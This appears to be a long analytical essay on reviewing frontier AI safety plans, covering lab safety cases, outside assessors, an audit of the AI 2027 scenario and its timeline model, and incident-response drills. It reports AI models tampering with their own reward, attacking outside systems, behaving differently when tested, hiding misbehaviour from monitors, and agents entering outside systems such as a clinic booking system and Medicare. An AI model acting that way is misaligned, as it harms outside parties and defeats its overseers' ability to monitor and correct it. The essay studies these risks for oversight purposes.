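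Anthropic suspected that the models had learned some of their recklessness from training environments that could be beaten by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

This is a good example of testing a premise instead of just discussing it. The result shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents, and Anthropic says cheating is not the only cause. The simulations also used another language model to invent the results of every action, so the simulated environment may not have been very realistic.

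OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

According to 卜, in the Wallstreetcn article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of staff looks for holes in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and sets out both in a dissent report. The training team has to answer the report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, OpenAI is to start pausing every run that depends on that case.

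This is much stronger than the arrangement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. The dissent report has the usual weakness of an assigned devil's advocate, which OpenAI could reduce by giving the job to someone who already doubts the case. The report's value also depends on how people respond to objections. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about practice environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

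The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* points out that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training. OpenAI was still putting them into effect when it published them. By November it was describing a wider system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI no longer thinks developers should train frontier models with live internet access, and it has its own strongest models try to break out of the training system so that staff can fix the weaknesses. Help Net Security reports that monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

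All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions, and a murder board would want to see the records.

### A murder board for an AI safety plan

The boards that already review these plans are mostly internal. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists several councils at Google, the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, and Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Their members can see confidential material and their advice carries weight, but many work for the company whose plan they are judging.

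A murder board could meet before each of the largest training runs, when there is a written safety case and the developer has not yet spent the money. Holloway's group suggested five to seven members for its panel on secret operations, which seems about right here too. The members should include someone who has trained large models, a computer-security specialist, an outside evaluator and someone who has judged safety cases for nuclear plants or aircraft. At least one should already think the plan is unsafe. None should own shares in the developer or expect to work for it soon.

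Finding such people will be hard, because most experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could keep a list of approved reviewers, but its founding companies should not be able to choose their own reviewers from the list.

The board should see the whole argument and the evidence behind it, including failed tests, past incidents and objections from staff. It should choose whom to interview. The developer can protect its commercial secrets by having the board work on site.

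Holloway's proposed panel could only advise, but an AI board should arguably have somewhat more power. A commander who ignores a warning may lose the mission and his own soldiers, whereas a developer that ignores one may put people outside the company at risk and still profit from launching first. Any three board members could be allowed to delay a run for up to 30 days while the developer answers their objection in writing. The company's directors could then overrule them, but would have to sign and publish their reasons. Without the time limit, the board might block a run indefinitely whenever it felt uneasy. Even a 30-day delay hurts a developer if its rivals don't have to wait, so developers would accept the rule more readily if it applied to all of them.

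### How OpenAI's outside assessors compare

Anthropic and OpenAI have made promises that overlap with this. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. The table draws on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Mother Jones.

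| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to and may withhold information on security, technical or intellectual-property grounds |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
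| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to an assumptions check. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. A safety case would need these premises, and people from outside the company will look for evidence against them.

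The assessors will have far longer than the six days that researchers spent on site investigating the Hugging Face incident. But thezvi and Mother Jones both conclude that OpenAI has not given the assessors employee-level access. (Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and thezvi notes that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. As described, they write reports and can't delay a run.

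The publication terms are better than a simple right of censorship. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal weakens its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can at least tell readers about the refusal.

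Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. At the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, thezvi writes, had been closely involved with the outside report on Hugging Face. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, including information that went to an outside review group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement in which the company denies dismissing them for raising concerns. The three say they acted within their duties. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful, so a murder board would need a written rule, agreed in advance, about what staff may tell it.

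Anthropic had outside testers before it made its pledge. Its *Voluntary commitments* names METR and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* noted that when Anthropic described its new security measures at the end of August, it was still planning an independent METR review of its incidents, while METR's review of OpenAI's incidents was already public.

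*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing permanent independent examiners inside AI companies, under standards set by the government. The proposal is partly modeled on the Pentagon, which stations its own inspectors in contractors' factories to find problems before a weapon fails. The examiners would not need to negotiate access for each new project. They could also supply a murder board with evidence, because after a year of watching a company they would know which records to request.

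### Why premises about AI are hard to judge

The planners of Eagle Claw had 18 months of data on how often their helicopters failed. Nobody has such data on AI systems more capable than almost all skilled adults. Shah and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, since developers have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence about them. A team checking DeepMind's plan should therefore expect to rate its largest assumptions "uncertain" and leave them there. For example, nobody can look up how often a new paradigm overturns AI research in a given year. The team can learn more about smaller assumptions, since an engineer can check in an afternoon whether a test environment is connected to the internet.

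The people who know most about these plans also have a stake in them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and complained that rushing from one launch to the next left too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Its decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it will sometimes give up a launch.

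One way to look for bias is to ask which assumptions suit the company. The continuity assumption suits DeepMind very well, because it implies that the company can safely keep building and correct its mistakes along the way. The assumption could still be true, but outsiders should examine it more closely than, say, the assumption that AI may surpass humans, which makes DeepMind's products sound more dangerous as well as more valuable.

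The hardest problem, which the earlier examples don't share, is that a model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track how often models recognize a test, and stop if the rate passes a set level. Shah and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually detect a misaligned model by studying its internal workings, but say the science is not yet good enough.

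Anthropic's incidents suggest that the opposite confusion is also dangerous, since its models may have kept treating real systems as part of a test. Training a model to satisfy its monitors can make matters worse, because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the monitoring in its training environments to avoid this.

A partial remedy is to compare what models do in tests with what they do in ordinary work inside the company, where there are fewer signs of a test. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, a developer can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time in similar situations. But if the model can tell the tests from real work, the developer learns very little from those results about what it does the rest of the time, so records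 of its ordinary work are valuable.

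## Walking through AI risk scenarios and incident responses

A ROC drill can help a developer find out what its staff would do if an AI agent escaped its test environment, which the developer may not know even after discovering that nobody has checked whether the environment is sealed. Readers can also use the drill's questions to examine written scenarios of how AI development might go wrong. This second use is only a proposal, but governments and research groups have already run exercises on AI incidents.

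### Auditing a passage of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might surpass people at every task by the end of 2027. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research while racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By August 2027, OpenBrain is running hundreds of thousands of copies of its Agent-3 system, and most of its human researchers can no longer contribute much.

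That month the White House asks a few officials to plan for an AI that "goes rogue". The intelligence agencies mainly fear that such an AI could escape and ally with a foreign adversary. Nobody is sure how to prevent this, but the government and OpenBrain agree to have "an emergency shutdown system for datacenters where anything suspicious is detected".

The reader audits this passage by splitting it into steps and asking, for each step, who acts, what they do, how they do it, what prompts them to act, and what everyone else is doing at the time. The reader may fill gaps with details from elsewhere in the story, but may not invent any.

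| Step | What the story supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Weaker AI systems, including Agent-2, monitor Agent-3, because people can read only a small part of its output | What counts as "suspicious" |
| Somebody reports it | Nothing | Who receives the report, and how quickly |
| Somebody decides | The government and OpenBrain both agreed to the system | Who can order a shutdown, and whether one can do it without the other |
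| The datacentre shuts down | An "emergency shutdown system" | Whether it cuts the power, the network or only the programs, and how long that takes |
| Others act meanwhile | DeepCent is two months behind | What copies in other datacentres do, and who tells the Chinese government why an American datacentre has gone dark |

Some of these blanks may be deliberate. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that nobody in the story knows what a plan would look like, so they may be predicting that officials will be unprepared. The log should therefore separate questions that the characters haven't answered from details that the writers left out. Real officials would find the questions more useful, since they may not have answered them either.

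Adding times and numbers exposes more problems. Suppose the monitors raise one false alarm per copy every 1,000 days (an invented rate). With 250,000 copies, that is 250 false alarms a day, so the system can't shut down a datacentre every time it detects "anything suspicious", and somebody has to judge the alarms. The copies work at about 30 times human speed, so if an official takes ten minutes to answer the phone, each copy has done the equivalent of five hours of human work.

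A switch at OpenBrain's datacentres would also address only part of the danger. It could interrupt an escape, but it couldn't stop the AI once it was running on a foreign adversary's computers. Whoever controls the switch also has a strong reason not to use it. The White House in the story believes that losing to China would be a catastrophe, and a two-month shutdown would use up the whole American lead.

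An earlier passage does better because it has an actor, an action, a trigger and a chain of reports. In February 2027, a monitoring system detects an unusual data transfer as Chinese spies steal Agent-2. It alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. However, nobody in the passage tries to stop the transfer, and an auditor would ask whether anyone could have.

### The dispute over the dates

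A walk-through takes the story's calendar as given. The calendar depends heavily on when OpenBrain gets a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story this happens in March 2027. The writers supported the date with a statistical model, which the computational physicist and blogger titotal examined in June 2025.

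The part of the model that drew the most criticism extends a trend in "time horizons". An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes 80% of the time. One version of the model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

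4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* gets. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) points out that the curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2029, wherever it starts.

A worked example shows how odd this is. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, an AI that starts at 15 minutes needs about 16 doublings, which take 37 months. An AI that starts at 15 *nanoseconds*, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, needs about 52 doublings, but the extra ones are so quick that it arrives only eight months later. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the shorter starting horizon would add more than 13 years.

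This curve had only about 40% of the weight, and ordinary exponential growth had a similar share. Even so, when a Reddit user ran the simulation with a start of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal also found that the model treated the starting horizon and the 10% figure as exactly known, though the 10% figure has an enormous effect on the result. One of the arguments for faster-than-exponential growth actually pointed the other way. It was that companies now release their models sooner after training them. If so, the older models really existed earlier than their release dates suggest, and recent progress has been slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove this argument.

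In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, admits "a few outright errors". The group had offered to pay for criticism and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Using Lifland's estimates, correcting the problems they raised and a few the group found itself moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

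The group stands by faster-than-exponential growth. Its main argument is that time horizons compare AI with people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. If AI reaches that level at some finite date, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady exponential. This is a good reply to the objection that an infinite horizon is absurd, but it doesn't justify making each doubling take 10% less time than the last, rather than 3% less. At 3%, the horizon would become infinite after 150 months instead of 45.

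They also disagree about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal thinks a model with so little evidence behind it shouldn't guide important decisions, and recommends plans that would work under great uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that the alternative is to rely on intuition alone, and that people can't avoid guessing. Someone who chooses a long training course without considering when advanced AI might arrive has in effect assumed that it is far away. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the AI Futures Project also wants robust plans, and a 30% chance is more than enough to justify preparing a shutdown procedure.

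A walk-through would not have revealed any of these errors in the model, because the dates in the story were consistent with each other. titotal found them by reading the code. The offer of payment worked much like a murder board that anyone could join.

### How the forecast has done so far

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by February 2026. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

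| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| An AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| Other companies are three to nine months behind the leader | The gap between the top American companies was two months at most |

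In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. At that pace, AI would be able to take over coding at the leading company by mid-2027. They judged the section on mid-2026 less accurate, because they had seen no sign of the Chinese government merging the country's AI research into one effort, as that section describes.

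Some of the rise from 65% may have occurred because the August grading dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The writers are also grading their own predictions. But they published their figures and reported several results that went against them.

The grades provide little evidence about the shutdown agreement, because knowing how fast OpenAI's revenue grew doesn't help predict who would be allowed to switch off a datacentre. Kokotajlo and colleagues warned from the start that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because until then they could extend existing trends.

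### Why a coherent story can be unlikely

Suppose somebody fills every blank in the table, so the monitors have a threshold, a named official has the authority, and engineers have timed the switch. The completed walk-through shows that the events could follow one another without contradiction. It doesn't show that they are likely, though readers easily confuse the two.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this confusion in experiments published in 1983. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations.

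The invasion and the break in relations together can't be more likely than the break alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which relations break down. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the break alone.

The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving people a reason for it. A long scenario like *AI 2027* does this repeatedly. Each month's events give a reason for the next month's, so the story becomes more believable as it goes on, even though each added event can only lower the probability of the whole. Acting the story out may strengthen the effect, as in the experiments where people who explained or imagined an outcome came to think it more likely.

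Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken woman who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When asked which was more probable, 85% of participants chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". Critics have argued that many people take the second statement to mean that she is *not* a feminist, in which case their answer would not be a mistake. That explanation works less well for the analysts, because each of them saw only one version of the question.

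The wording of the question does affect how many people make the error. In another of the 1983 problems, about heart attacks, 65% of participants made it when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. An audit team could ask each member, "Out of 100 ways the next five years might go, in how many does a developer have to shut down a datacentre in a hurry?" Members would write down an answer before reading the scenario and again afterwards.

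Raising an estimate is sometimes reasonable. A reader who had never thought of an AI seeking protection from a foreign government has learned of another way trouble could arise, and may raise their estimate of trouble in general. But their estimate for this particular story should stay below the general one.

### What detail is good for

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true but says it is still valuable to work out specific possibilities in detail, even unlikely ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this with the American military's games about a war over Taiwan. They say that describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed.

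The shutdown passage is a good example. "If an AI goes rogue, we will switch it off" doesn't specify who has the switch, an omission that is easy to miss in an abstract argument. Two people could debate whether a rogue AI is likely without noticing that neither knows who has it. The table makes that gap visible whether the chance of needing the switch is 50% or 2%.

This defence holds only for gaps that would also matter in other scenarios. Who can order a shutdown matters in almost any scenario where something goes wrong at a datacentre, while what to do with a two-month lead over China matters only if there is such a lead. A team can sort its log by auditing a second scenario with different premises and keeping the gaps that appear in both. One such scenario is "Slopworld", which titotal wrote for a contest the AI Futures Project ran to encourage rival scenarios, though he doesn't present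 it as a forecast.

### Rehearsing the response to an agent's break-in

A developer can also use the drill on its own staff. In this invented example, a company in San Francisco has given an agent a week-long research task. At six on Friday evening, an analyst reading the agent's records sees that the agent has logged in to the booking system of a chain of clinics in Singapore, where it is nine on Saturday morning.

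The participants are the analyst, the duty engineer, the head of security, a lawyer, the head of government relations and the deputy chief executive. A director runs the drill, and a script sets what the agent does, so this is not a wargame.

"I stop the run," says the duty engineer. "It takes two minutes." The analyst objects that this will erase the agent's temporary machine, along with the only record of which patients' details the agent opened. They agree that the engineer will cut the machine's network connection, copy everything on it, and then end the run.

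The head of security says he will call the clinics as soon as the lawyer approves the wording. The lawyer says she will approve it once security has confirmed what the agent read, which may take three days. Both have read the company's response plan correctly. The plan requires them to notify outsiders "promptly after assessment", but nobody has decided when the assessment counts as finished.

The head of government relations plans to tell the authorities after the clinics, so she would be three days late too. She also discovers she has a phone number for the American cybersecurity agency but not for Singapore's.

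The repair is to replace "after assessment" with a trigger people can recognize. The clock starts when anyone at the company has good reason to believe that an agent entered an outside system. The first call then covers what the company knows, what it doesn't know yet, and when it will call again. After a second run, the log might contain this timetable:

| Time after the analyst's report | Who | Action | If that fails |
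|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Duty engineer | Cuts the agent's connection, copies the machine and ends the run; needs nobody's permission | Cut the network for the whole group of machines |
| 1 hour | Head of security | Pauses every other run with the same setup | The duty engineer pauses them |
| 2 hours | Head of security | Calls the clinics and gives them the time of entry and the account used | Ask Singapore's cybersecurity agency to reach them |
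| 6 hours | Head of government relations | Informs the Singaporean and American agencies | The deputy chief executive calls |
| 24 hours | Lawyer | Sends all of them a written account, even if it is incomplete | The deputy chief executive signs it without her |
| 72 hours | Deputy chief executive | Sends a second account and decides whether the paused runs may restart | They stay paused |

The hours are invented, and the company's lawyers would have to check them against each country's laws. The victim may also have its own deadlines. European data-protection law, for example, generally gives an organization 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell its regulator. A clinic that doesn't know about the breach can't tell its regulator or its patients, or change the password.

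The timetable assumes that ending the run ends the intrusion, so the most useful branch to rehearse is probably one where it doesn't. The director takes everyone back to the ten-minute mark and says, "You have ended the run, and the clinics' server is still trying to contact your machine." The agent has left a program running there that only the clinics can remove, so the call planned for the two-hour mark must now happen immediately, before the head of security looks at any other run.

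On the next repetition, the director can say that the head of security is on a long flight. Somebody should also call the numbers on the contact list, since a tabletop drill won't reveal any that are out of date.

### The Medicare case

A real case took much longer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

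OpenAI learned of the access at least a month after it happened. The government heard 10 to 40 days after that, depending on when in August the company found out. In the invented timetable, the government hears within six hours.

The drill does not address the first delay, because its clock starts when an analyst notices something. To address that delay, a developer would need to start the walk-through at the moment of entry and ask which record would show the entry, who reads that record, and how often. If nobody reads it until they have a reason to, the developer has found a gap in its monitoring.

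Drills address delays like the second one, but the dates alone don't show what caused it. OpenAI's staff may have been waiting for each other, like the lawyer and the head of security. They may have needed weeks to work out whose system it was or whether the access was real. Or senior people may have known enough to call and decided to wait. A rehearsal can help with the first problem and perhaps a little with the second, but it can't make a company report something it has decided to hold back. So there is no good basis for saying that a drill would have led OpenAI to report sooner.

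The case does show why "aware" needs a definition. An analyst may suspect something on the 3rd, a manager may confirm it on the 15th, and the chief executive may hear about it on the 28th. Unless the company has decided beforehand which of these events counts as becoming aware, it can honestly give three different answers about how long it waited.

### Exercises on AI incidents

Most published exercises on AI are tabletop exercises, in which participants take roles and talk through their response to a simulated event. Some are also wargames.

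In RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise (2025), players acted as senior American national security officials facing a destructive cyberattack by AI systems. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they thought a foreign government, a criminal group or the AI itself was responsible, and it was hard to determine which. The officials in *AI 2027* would have the same difficulty with a rogue AI that had a foreign protector.

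The AI Futures Project ran its own exercises before publishing that scenario in April 2025. It reports about 25 on the scenario's main page and "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different people, on its team page. The exercises influenced the scenario, so the two are not independent pieces of evidence.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two exercises on security incidents involving AI, in June and September 2024. They led to a January 2025 guide on how companies and government agencies should voluntarily share information about such incidents. This is close to what a ROC drill should produce, since the participants left with an agreed way to share information.

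*Intelligence Rising* is a longer-running game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. In 2024 its organizers reported that, in 43 games over four years, races between teams made the simulated world less stable, and good outcomes usually needed cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

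| Exercise | Participants | Wargame? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, *Robot Insurgency*, 2025 | Players acting as senior US officials | No; they responded to a prepared attack |
| AI Futures Project, up to April 2025 | Hundreds of people over all the sessions | Yes |
| CISA, September 2024 | About 150 people from government and industry | No |
| CISA, June 2024 | More than 50 people from government and industry | No |
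| *Intelligence Rising*, 2020–2024 | Teams in 43 games | Yes |

Findings from AI risk exercises are mostly the organizers' impressions. Nobody can rerun the same crisis with a better-prepared group, and the people who join these exercises are probably more worried about AI risk than the officials who would be on duty in a real crisis. The designers also choose how capable the AI is, so a game in which it overwhelms the players is not evidence that a real AI would overwhelm officials.

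The wargames are better for exploring what rivals might do, such as whether a government would keep to a treaty once it fell behind. They are less useful to the company with an agent in a clinic's booking system, because the company mostly needs to know who makes the decisions. CISA's format is a better model for that because it brings companies and agencies together. If the clinics and the Singaporean agency had also taken part, the lawyer who wanted to wait three days would have had to explain the delay to the clinics, whose patients' records were exposed.
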